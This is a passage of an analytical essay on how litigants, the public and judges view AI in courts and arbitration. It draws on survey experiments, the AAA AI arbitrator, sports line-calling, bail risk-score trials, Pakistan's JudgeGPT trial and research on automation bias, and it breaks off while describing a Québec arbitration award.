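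The fall in appeals is good only if the rulings are right. An appeal is one of the few ways to discover that a recommendation was wrong, and a fluent explanation of a bad recommendation might discourage appeals as much as an explanation of a good one. Explanations could therefore have the same effect as a nominal reviewer, making people more willing to accept rulings without correcting errors. Unlike a nominal reviewer, though, a reason specific to John's case gives his lawyer something to check.

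### Telling people what can go wrong

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, report results much less favourable to hybrid procedures than the studies above, which suggested that people accept them easily. They analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. For each subject, participants saw one of five descriptions. The first described human officials. The second described the benefits of using AI, and the other three each added one risk: that the government comes to depend on the system, that people can hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody can see how it works.

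Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they were losing control of its decisions. The averages below are for bail, calculated from the published regressions.

| What participants read about bail | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide on their own | 3.26 | 4.21 |
| An AI risk score makes decisions faster and more consistent | 3.64 | 4.64 |
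| The same, but judges defer to the AI and lose their skills | 2.69 | 5.41 |
| The same, but defendants can hardly challenge the AI | 2.85 | 5.22 |
| The same, but the AI's criteria are secret | 2.75 | 5.37 |

When people read only about the benefits, they trusted the government more but also felt less in control. When they also read about a risk, their trust fell below its level for human judges and they felt much less in control. Across the three subjects, between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which AI gains support by making services more efficient and then loses it as wider use makes the problems visible.

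The descriptions were one-sided, however. The human judges in the bail story suffer from fatigue and cognitive biases, so the first rise in trust may show only that people like better service. The descriptions of risks are just as slanted in the other direction. One says that a system intended as progress has become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", so it is unsurprising that trust fell. The experiment shows that people care about these risks when somebody describes them vividly, but not how many would think of them unprompted or how they would react to a calmer account that included the court's reply.

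This result is compatible with the 2026 experiments, even though one study found that people hardly care whether the judge scrutinises the recommendation and the other found that trust collapses when judges stop doing so. Chen and colleagues asked how fair a procedure was, whereas Wuttke and colleagues asked about the whole country, for instance whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. Someone could think that John got a fair bail hearing and still worry about a country where every bail hearing starts with a computer's recommendation.

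The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. In the bail story that mentions only benefits, the AI makes the initial assessment, so the procedure is a hybrid or close to one. That story did not reduce trust, just as the hybrid court did not reduce perceived fairness. It did increase the sense of lost control, which a question about procedural fairness could easily fail to measure.

The remaining disagreement is about judges who defer. Participants in the 2026 experiments knew when a judge's review was brief, but they may not have thought about what brief reviews lead to over thousands of cases. Wuttke's participants did not have to work this out, because they read a story in which judges had lost the ability to question the software and experts were alarmed. They read all these details together, so it is impossible to say which had the negative effect.

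If people care more about the consequences than about how brief the review is, their approval of a nominal reviewer is probably fragile and would last only until a newspaper reported what the reviewer had missed. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Participants would read about a hybrid court with a brief review, and half of them would also read, without expert commentary or adjectives, that the judge had approved all of the last thousand recommendations. Both groups would then rate how fair the procedure was and how much control they felt they had.

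## Paid experiments, deployed systems and surveys

The people who rated hybrid courts lost nothing if the judge approved a bad recommendation. Someone may say that machines shouldn't judge people and still choose a machine when money is at stake, or may approve of machines until one rules against them. Economists test for this by paying participants according to the rulings they receive. A few employers, arbitration bodies and sports leagues have let machines decide, or help decide, questions that matter to real people.

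### A game with real fines

In a laboratory game that imitates sentencing, participants played 20 rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed after every round. Four members of each group received 200 points and chose how many to put into a common project. Each of the four then earned:

income = 200 − own contribution + 0.5 × everyone's contributions

Four members of the group each had 200 points to contribute or keep. If all four contributed everything, they earned 400 points each, and if nobody contributed, they kept their 200. A member who held back a point gained half a point, but each of the other three lost half a point. The rule required them to contribute everything, and anyone who contributed less was fined. The fifth member, an observer who never contributed, served as the human judge, and rule breakers chose whether the observer or a computer would fine them. After the last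 round, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid €0.037 for each point earned in it.

There were three versions of the game.

| Version | The computer | The observer | Fine for contributing 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Followed a published table | Followed the same table | 95 |
| Mild or severe | Picked one of two published tables at random | Chose between the same two tables | 95 or 150 |
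| Unknown | Followed no published table | Followed no published table | Participants could not tell in advance |

A fine of 95 points was worth about €3.50. Under the fixed table, nobody could profit from breaking the rule, since someone who contributed only 100 points gained 50 by holding back and then lost 95 to the fine. Participants still contributed only about 166 points on average, compared with about 159 in each of the other two versions. These differences were not statistically significant.

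Participants who had broken the rule badly and didn't know how severe the fine would be preferred the computer, which is the opposite of what general algorithm aversion would predict. But they may simply have expected the computer to fine them less. In the second version, the average fine from a computer that picks at random is 122.5 points for someone who contributed 100. The observer is the better choice only for people who expect leniency, and someone who has just kept most of their points has little reason to expect it. D'Amato's argument for computer judges appeals to litigants who fear prejudice, but such judges may also appeal to people who have done something that deserves anger, because a computer cannot get angry.

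The observers were generally reluctant to let the algorithm decide. They were more willing when they had no discretion over the fine, perhaps because they then had little power to give up.

Participants also rated how fair their fines were, and the ratings for the human and the computer differed significantly in only one of six comparisons. In the version with two tables, participants thought a mild fine was fairer when the observer had chosen it than when the computer had picked it at random (*p* = 0.0002). They also rated the observer's mild fines as fairer in this version than in the other two, and severe fines as less fair when the observer had chosen to be severe than when the fixed table applied. People seem to judge a human's ruling partly by what the human could have done instead. A fine of 95 points shows some mercy if an observer who could have taken 150 chose it, but not if a computer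 drew it at random. This is roughly what Lind and Tyler's relational theory would predict.

The similar ratings elsewhere are weaker evidence than they look, because participants chose who would fine them and rated only the one they chose, so those who disliked the computer could avoid it. The computer also only looked up a number, so nobody had to trust it to weigh evidence.

### Work assigned by a machine

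In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues studied workers who collected products from lists in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. For 15 days, half of the workers, chosen at random, got their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half got them from a person. The workers did not choose between the two, and both groups' lists followed the same rule.

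Workers rated the machine's assignments as fairer by about one standard deviation. In the robot court experiments, humans were rated as fairer, and the gap was about a quarter to a third as large. Workers who got their lists from the machine were also 15.56 to 17.86% more productive, and the difference lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone cannot explain it. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern with a second group of warehouse workers.

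A plausible explanation is that workers suspect a human of giving the easy lists to friends. They also receive many lists and can compare them with their colleagues', so they can see whether the machine is consistent, which a litigant with one case usually can't. A list of products to collect also needs little personalisation. The result fits the framework of Qin and colleagues rather well, but it would be a mistake to expect the same in a criminal court, because the machine made no accusations and the worst it could do to a worker was assign a tedious list.

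### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926, now offers something partly like John Smith's fictional automated arbitration. It opened its "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA trained the software on its own past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards.

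Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 from a builder for extra work. If both agree to use the tool, the case goes through the following steps, which come from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The roofer and the builder submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises these, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The software writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. The parties comment on it for the human arbitrator.
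3. The arbitrator reviews and edits the software's summaries of the key issues. The software then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
4. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues the final version.

The AAA AI Arbitrator is a hybrid procedure, despite its name. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, a human is responsible for finding and correcting any errors before issuing the award.

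The parties' check is the most interesting step for the theory of procedural justice. According to the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, argues that reflecting parties' claims back to them can make the procedure fairer and the outcome easier to accept. Human arbitrators seldom show the parties a draft of what they think each side has said. If the software has missed an invoice, the roofer can point this out before anyone decides the case, which gives him some process control and a sign that his argument has registered.

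But he sees neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award. He can correct the software if it misstates his argument, but not if it misreads the contract, so the arbitrator has to catch that kind of mistake. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of the machine's work rather than independent judges. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a favourable opinion piece from May 2026, is more hopeful and argues that arbitrators will take extra care because they will know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few cases, but people rarely still see their work as an experiment after a hundred cases.

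By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AAA's AI arbitrator had issued no awards. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report, attributes this partly to the rule that both sides must consent, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. The AAA has since opened the tool to two-party commercial disputes without live witnesses. It advertises the tool's savings but does not say how many awards the tool has issued.

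The savings are also hard to interpret. In October 2025, before the tool opened, the AAA reported that "early testing" showed cases finishing 20 to 25% faster and costing at least 35% less. It now attributes the same percentages to "early results". Since there had been no awards by March, the original figures cannot come from finished cases, and the AAA has not explained what the newer ones are based on. It also told Bloomberg Government that the tool could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). Comparing the low ends and the high ends of those ranges gives a time saving of 40 to 50%, about double the advertised 20 to 25%.

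### Why low uptake is weak evidence of aversion

A case reaches the AI arbitrator only if both sides want it to, so the missing awards are weak evidence that people dislike machine rulings as much in practice as they do in surveys. If half of all parties were willing, and each side's willingness were independent of the other's, both sides would agree in only a quarter of eligible disputes, and if a fifth were willing, in only one in 25. Agreement is even less likely once a dispute has begun. A builder who owes a roofer money, for example, may refuse a faster procedure because he is happy to wait.

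Most contracts behind today's disputes also predate the tool, so few can contain a clause that sends disputes to it. We cannot calculate a refusal rate without knowing how many disputes were eligible and how many parties received the offer.

Some parties may avoid the software for legal reasons even if they think it is excellent. The roofer wants an award that a court will enforce, and Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* warns that a losing party might claim the arbitrators exceeded their powers by using AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that the California Senate approved a bill in January 2026 that would stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and that a Canadian court has since set aside an award for overreliance on AI. The risk may be smaller in the United States, where federal law gives courts few grounds to overturn an award.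 David Horton, a law professor who spoke to Bloomberg Government, doubts that even an invented citation would be enough by itself, but parties still have little reason to take the risk.

Lawyers usually advise on these choices, and many are sceptical. Even the favourable opinion piece on the AAA's site reports that people in arbitration commonly say AI will never be able to resolve disputes. So there is probably some aversion, but the number of awards doesn't show how much.

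High uptake would be ambiguous too. A roofer with a small claim might choose the AI arbitrator because he can't afford anything else. Gorer warns of a two-tier system in which large disputes get long human deliberation and small ones go to software. Relational theorists would expect the roofer to see such a system as less fair.

The AAA's Resolution Simulator might provide better evidence. It produces a non-binding outcome from one party's submission, so it does not need the other side's consent, and the AAA hopes it will make people less sceptical. If many parties tried the simulator but did not go on to use the AI arbitrator, legal risk and the other side's refusal might still explain some of the non-use, but unfamiliarity would explain less. A more informative test would randomly vary whether eligible parties must opt in to the AI arbitrator or opt out of it.

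### Line calls and strike zones

Professional athletes cannot refuse a machine's ruling without giving up the match. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling in 2025, after the Australian Open and the US Open had done so. Players kept competing, but that is weak evidence that they approved, and several openly doubted the system's calls.

The largest protest came on 6 July 2025, when the system's operators mistakenly switched off part of it during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. It missed three calls in one game. Pavlyuchenkova was a point from winning that game when Kartal hit a ball long and the system didn't call it out. The umpire ordered the players to replay the point, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she won the match. She complained that the umpire had seen the ball land out and should have called it himself. The club apologised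 and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand.

Pavlyuchenkova's complaint was partly about the umpire. When the machine failed to make a call on Centre Court, the umpire had the point replayed instead of making the call. People who design hybrid procedures often assume that the human will step in when the machine fails.

Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball has let the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge the umpire's call on a pitch, and a camera system then decides whether it was a ball or a strike. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. The machine can therefore overrule a human, whereas the AAA's software drafts an award and a human makes the final decision.

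When the league tried this in its 2025 preseason games, players made an average of 4.1 challenges per game and won 52.2% of them, or about two overturned calls per game. Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so this doesn't mean umpires are wrong half the time. In the league's own survey of fans, 72% said the system had a positive effect on their experience and 10% said it had a negative one.

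Machine rulings in sport have several advantages that a court would struggle to reproduce. Whether a ball touched a line can be measured, and spectators can see the answer on a screen within seconds. Both sides also face the same system many times, so a player who loses one close call can expect to win another. Baseball players choose which calls go to the machine, which gives them the slight control that Dietvorst's forecasters wanted.

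### What the public thinks

Surveys let researchers ask about systems that do not exist yet, although they do not show how people react to a real ruling. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025. The respondents read about a tenant and a landlord who each consult an AI tool about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool settles the dispute without a human judge.

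On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' average agreement that the benefits of this second tool outweighed its risks was 3.28. The margin of error is about 0.1, so the average is slightly above the midpoint. The average for AI legal advice was almost identical, at 3.29. This is surprising if people object less to a machine that advises than to one that decides, as the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues suggests.

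The wording may explain part of this result. Kieslich and colleagues call the second use "legal mediation" and say its results could range from binding decisions to recommendations. Some respondents wrote that they liked the idea for out-of-court settlements, and one added that a judge must have the final say in court proceedings. These people may have approved of a less powerful system than the one in the story. Earlier surveys in Germany and the Netherlands, which Kieslich and colleagues review, found low approval for AI in the legal system. A dispute over a rented flat also sounds less alarming than "deciding on legal cases", one earlier survey's description of the task.

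Respondents most often mentioned errors as a risk of AI settling the dispute, followed by the lack of a human element. The benefits they mentioned most were savings of time and money, and they mentioned more neutral decisions less often. Some also thought it would be a relief not to face a human judge. Respondents disagreed sharply about what a machine can consider. One wrote that "AI takes much more into account than a judge could", while another feared that it would force an unusual case into a familiar pattern.

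Kieslich and colleagues then looked at which respondents were more accepting of AI in court. Each extra point of belief that AI recommendations are fair went with 0.31 points more acceptance. This is nearly a restatement, since people who think AI is fair and trustworthy will naturally see more benefit in it. People who thought German courts unfair, and people who had experienced more discrimination, were no more or less accepting of AI than others. These two results are more informative, and they count against the idea that people turn to AI because human judges have let them down, at least in a country where trust in the courts is moderate. However, all the predictors together explained only 11% of the variation in people's answers.

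### What judges think

Judges have a different stake in AI because they would use it rather than be subject to its rulings. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, about 38% did not use AI in their work. Most of the others used it only occasionally, and they preferred tools built into legal research services to general chatbots. The judges' attitudes were almost evenly split between optimism and concern, and many expressed both. They expected AI to save time but worried about invented cases and about losing their skills.

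A random sample is much better than a sample of volunteers, but the judges still chose whether to reply. Of the 112 who replied, 38% did not use AI, which leaves about 69 who did. The true share of users in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who have never used AI might well ignore an email about it, and then 38% would underestimate the share of non-users.

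*Judging AI* describes an experiment with 317 judges recruited through the National Judicial College, an American training institution. The researchers randomly assigned each judge to read one of three messages about AI: one about how it would enhance the judge's role, one about how it would make work more efficient, or one that was neutral. Judges who read that AI would enhance their role trusted it more, thought it more useful and were more willing to adopt it. The effects were modest. The message accounted for 2% of the variation in trust, 6% in perceived usefulness and 4% in willingness to adopt AI.

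These judges resemble the observers in the fines game, who were reluctant to hand over decisions when they had discretion. A message that AI will enhance the judge's role may work because it implies that the judge will keep discretion. The judges also trusted AI more for research and education than for sentencing, bail or parole.

Arbitrators seem to make a similar distinction. The law firm White & Case (2025) and Queen Mary University of London surveyed arbitrators, lawyers, companies and others who take part in international arbitration. According to Legal Futures' *Arbitration specialists split on faster procedures but see role for AI*, respondents generally approved of AI for administrative tasks but showed "strong resistance" to it for tasks that require discretion and judgment. In a very small survey described in Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, 12 of 15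 arbitrators did not use AI in their arbitration work, and none admitted to drafting awards with it. One said that the parties had bargained for his reasons, not the machine's. Arbitrators also have a financial interest in limiting AI's role.

### Does using AI make people trust it?

In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Jus Mundi, a legal research company that sells AI tools, published a survey of arbitration professionals. Those who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not. This comparison does not establish the headline claim of the AAA's press release, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). Both organisations would benefit if more lawyers believed that claim, though the finding is plausible.

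People who already trust AI are more likely to start using it, so a survey can find more trust among users than non-users even if using AI doesn't increase trust. Suppose 50 of 100 arbitration lawyers trust AI, and 40 of them start using it, along with 10 of the other 50. If nobody changes their mind, a survey would find that 80% of users trust AI but only 20% of non-users do. Lawyers who try AI and lose faith in it may also stop using it, so a survey of regular users would miss them.

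The other surveys do not settle whether experience with AI makes people more accepting of it. In *Judging AI*, earlier experience with AI was the strongest predictor of both trust and willingness to adopt it, but the researchers did not randomly assign that experience. Kieslich and colleagues found no significant link between how often Germans used generative AI and how much they accepted its use in court. The estimate was positive, though, and implies that daily users would score about 0.35 points higher on acceptance than people who never use it. The analysis also controlled for how fair people thought AI was, which would hide part of the effect if using AI makes people think it fairer and therefore accept it more in court.

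Experience can also make people less willing to rely on a machine, as it did with Dietvorst's forecasters after they saw the model's errors. Whether lawyers come to trust AI through use probably depends on how well it works, how often they notice its mistakes and how much those mistakes harm them. To find out, the AAA could give the tool to a random half of the arbitrators who volunteer to try it, make the rest wait six months, and ask both groups how much they trust AI at the start and end of that period.

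## Automation bias in those who decide with a machine's help

An arbitrator who trusts a drafting tool may stop checking its drafts. The public is unlikely to press for more careful checks, since people who read about hybrid courts mostly did not mind if the human review was brief. The litigant therefore depends on the arbitrator to catch a bad draft before signing it.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

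Participants in Skitka's flight simulations made errors of omission as well as commission. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had some participants watch simulated cockpit instruments with an automated aid that was usually right, and others watch them without one. The instruments were easy enough to read, but participants with the aid had often stopped reading them. They missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while participants without the aid missed only 3% of the same events.

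This is better evidence that automation causes mistakes than the errors of commission are. Those errors have no comparison group, because people without an aid receive no bad directives to follow.

Parasuraman and Manzey explained both kinds of error as failures of attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People watch an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This is partly sensible, because the system is usually right and the other tasks also matter, but a long run without visible failures encourages people to check less and less often. Some people who follow a wrong directive never check the other information, while others look at it without taking it in because they already think they know the answer. Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals.

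Suppose John signs forty awards a day at the arbitration centre, all drafted by software. In his first week he opens every file, and every photograph matches the draft. By the third month he opens a file only when the draft looks odd. A draft that wrongly describes a lens as clean does not look odd, so he signs it. Better software could make this worse, because John would find fewer mistakes and have less reason to keep looking. The number of bad awards might still fall, but the ones that remained would be harder to catch.

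### Why agreement is not enough

How often people agree with the machine is a poor measure of automation bias, because a judge who agrees with a correct recommendation after reading the file has done nothing wrong.

If software drafts 100 awards and gets ten of them wrong, two arbitrators can each agree with it 94% of the time and still issue very different numbers of bad awards. An arbitrator who reads every file, corrects six of the bad drafts and signs the rest issues four bad awards. One who reads nothing, reverses six correct drafts on a whim and signs the rest issues sixteen.

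To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know which drafts were wrong or whether the arbitrator opened the files. Skitka and her colleagues knew both the right answers and what the instruments showed, because they had designed the task. Researchers who study real courts rarely know either. They also need to know what a judge would have decided without the machine, since the judge might have made the same mistake unaided.

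### Lay people with risk scores and expert advice

Most laboratory studies of legal decisions have found that people follow algorithms too little rather than too much. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, lay people predicted defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score itself. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also covered in that review, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

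Copying the machine is still not a good policy for judges. A reviewer is there to catch the machine's errors, and one who always copies it will catch none. Green and Chen's participants would have struggled to catch them because they could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach noted that when these participants departed from the algorithm's advice, they also tended to hurt Black defendants.

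In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received equivalent predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

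In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a group stereotype, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. An official who did the same might correct the machine's mistakes about one group but approve its mistakes about another. Someone who looked only at the overall rate of agreement would miss this.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in their third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. They ran it shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but exposure to the scandal was not randomly assigned, and civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

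These experiments test whether people defer more to machines than to experts, but not whether they check the advice they get from either. A person who accepts all advice from both would show no automation bias in this design but would still be a poor reviewer.

The two Japanese experiments in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* have a similar limitation. In Japan, lay judges decide sentences with professional judges. The experimenters asked 1,735 people in one experiment and 1,731 in the other to imagine themselves as lay judges. In one story, a woman had strangled her sleeping husband. Some participants read that he had regularly beaten her, and others that she was tired of his chronic illness. In the other, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

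For half of the participants, an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI system recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). If they had trusted the judge more than the AI, they would have been harsher when the judge recommended prison, but the two groups' choices did not differ significantly in either experiment. The circumstances of the killing mattered far more, with an average of 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the wife who was tired of caring for her husband.

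The experimenters had expected participants to side with the human judge when there were mitigating circumstances, and they conclude that jurors may give equal weight to judges and AI. But the averages would look the same whether participants seriously considered both recommendations, ignored both, or split evenly between following the judge and following the AI, and there was no comparison group without recommendations. More than half of the participants also failed at least one question about what they had read, which left 787 and 860 people in the main analyses. The results count against a strong preference for either source, but they cannot show whether jurors would defer to an AI system that nobody contradicted.

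### Real judges and risk scores

Judges in real courts have more information than people in these experiments, and their decisions have consequences. The best evidence about judges comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit another crime. A formula turns the score into a recommendation about bail.

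In the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The judge could release people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. A judge who departed from the recommendation might therefore have had a good reason that the score did not reflect.

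*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The researchers computed the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it, so they could measure how often the judge would have agreed with it anyway. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in four Utah counties. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation.

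| Trial | Cases | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 1,891 | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Utah | 9,855 | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The Dane County judge agreed with the algorithm three times out of four when shown its recommendation, and nearly as often when not shown it, so the high rate of agreement alone doesn't show blind deference. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. On balance, it reversed a little under a fifth of the decisions in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed. When shown a recommendation of cash bail, the judge still gave the defendant a signature bond in 48% of cases.

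Utah is a useful comparison because its judges decide bail without a hearing. They read the charges, an officer's statement of a paragraph or two and any criminal records they choose to look up. When the recommendation was release without bail, judges who saw it still set cash bail 72% of the time, compared with 80% when they could not see it, even though having so little information might have led them to rely heavily on a score. Utah's judges were harsher than the recommendations, while Dane County's judge tended to be more lenient. In both places, seeing the recommendation moved judges towards it by about 6 points.

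Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether seeing the recommendation made the judge's decisions more accurate. An accurate decision, in their sense, imposes cash bail on people who would otherwise commit a crime or miss court, and releases the rest without it. The difficulty is that nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem. The number of people on whom the judge needlessly imposed bail can be written as:

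needless bail = people who would have behaved if released − people released who did behave

Nobody can observe the first number on the right, but chance should make it about the same share of cases in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's rate of needless bail from the other's. The researchers can therefore calculate whether the recommendation changed the judge's error rate, but not the error rate itself.

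The study found that the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate, or how often the judge imposed needless bail or mistakenly released someone. The recommendations could still have corrected the judge in some cases and led the judge into error in others, leaving the average unchanged. Deferring to the algorithm more often would probably not have helped, because the algorithm alone was no more accurate than the judge and was worse on some outcomes.

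Both trials are good evidence against blanket deference to this score. The Dane County trial is weaker evidence about judges in general, because only one judge took part. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, also argue that a trial's design may change how closely a judge follows the score. People like to treat similar cases consistently, so a judge who sees recommendations in only half of the cases may decide to ignore them.

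In a simple version of Raji and Liu's model, a judge follows the score's recommendations only after seeing them in more than a fixed share of cases. If that share is 60%, the judge ignores them in a trial that shows them in half of cases, but starts following them when the court adopts the score for everyone. The trial would then greatly understate the score's eventual influence. Raji and Liu also say that wider use could reduce this influence, because a judge might see more of the score's mistakes or receive more warnings about high-risk defendants than the court can act on.

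### Uneven overrides in Virginia

Virginia's courts routinely use a risk score to identify people convicted of drug, fraud and larceny offences who might safely receive probation or another alternative to jail. Yi-Jen Ho studied more than 50,000 such convictions. According to the Tulane University press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the score's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. But when the score recommended an alternative for a low-risk offender, judges declined it more often if the offender was Black. Black offenders received alternatives 6% less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were about a month longer.

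This looks like selective adherence in real courtrooms. But sentencing records cannot show what the judges were thinking, and the judges may have known things about the offenders that are not in the data.

Ho also found that about 14% of offenders reoffended when judges accepted a recommended alternative, compared with 25.71% when judges chose jail. He concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. But judges may have seen signs of risk that the score missed and jailed the people who showed them, in which case the higher figure would partly reflect good judgment about whom to jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work on Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who estimated that following every recommendation would have meant less incarceration but slightly more reoffending. That estimate has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the people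 judges jailed would have behaved like released people with the same score.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that the recommendations lost influence over time. Under the attention account, their influence would have grown if judges had become complacent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore conclude that the research gives no sign of judges over-relying on risk scores. That seems right about average behaviour, but frequent overrides don't prove that judges check carefully, since they can also ignore a recommendation without thinking.

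Angelova and colleagues, in a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such addresses did little to predict who would misbehave.

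### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A judge can ignore a risk score without doing extra work, because the score is only a number and the judge has to make the decision anyway. A language model can save the judge hours by finding the law and drafting the ruling. A judge who distrusts the draft has to redo that work, so judges are presumably more tempted to accept a draft than a risk score.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report the largest trial of such a tool. Working with Pakistan's judiciary, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. It cites the passages it retrieves in footnotes, which judges can open and check. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups:

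- 1,197 judges received access to JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it in their work.
- 180 judges received access and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received only the general course.

Training greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Those who learned how to use it sent an average of about 212 prompts each, while those who had access but took only the general course sent about 25.

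A district with a typical share of judges who had both access to the tool and specific training also resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than a district with no such judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average. This estimate is based on districts rather than individual judges, and it covers only one year after the first judges were trained. It also cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

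Mehmood and colleagues then checked whether quality had suffered. The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases barely changed and may have fallen slightly. They also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began, without labels showing which was which. The model picked the later opinion as better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and specific training, and 42% of the time for the control group. In a check on this method, two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

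None of this shows whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. A well-written opinion can misstate the law, and the people who lose under it may be unable to afford an appeal or may be too easily persuaded by its fluency. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but they will take years. The judges reported spending no more time on legal research than before, even though their districts resolved more cases. This could mean the tool made them more efficient or that they checked less.

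The chat logs come closer to measuring over-reliance. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a legal conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the tool to assess what the right decision was, supply reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from them. Mehmood and colleagues call this last kind of use *substantive AI delegation*.

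A judge who asks an AI tool for a complete draft has delegated the part of the job that litigants most expect her to do. This is not necessarily automation bias, because she may check every line. Researchers could test whether judges check by giving them closed cases and a version of the tool that sometimes gives wrong answers, then recording how many of those answers they correct.

### An award built on invented authorities

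One arbitrator in Québec did not check enough, if at all. A residential care provider called Osman wanted about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority. Under the relevant agreement, Osman or the association representing it had 90 days to give notice of a disagreement. The association gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

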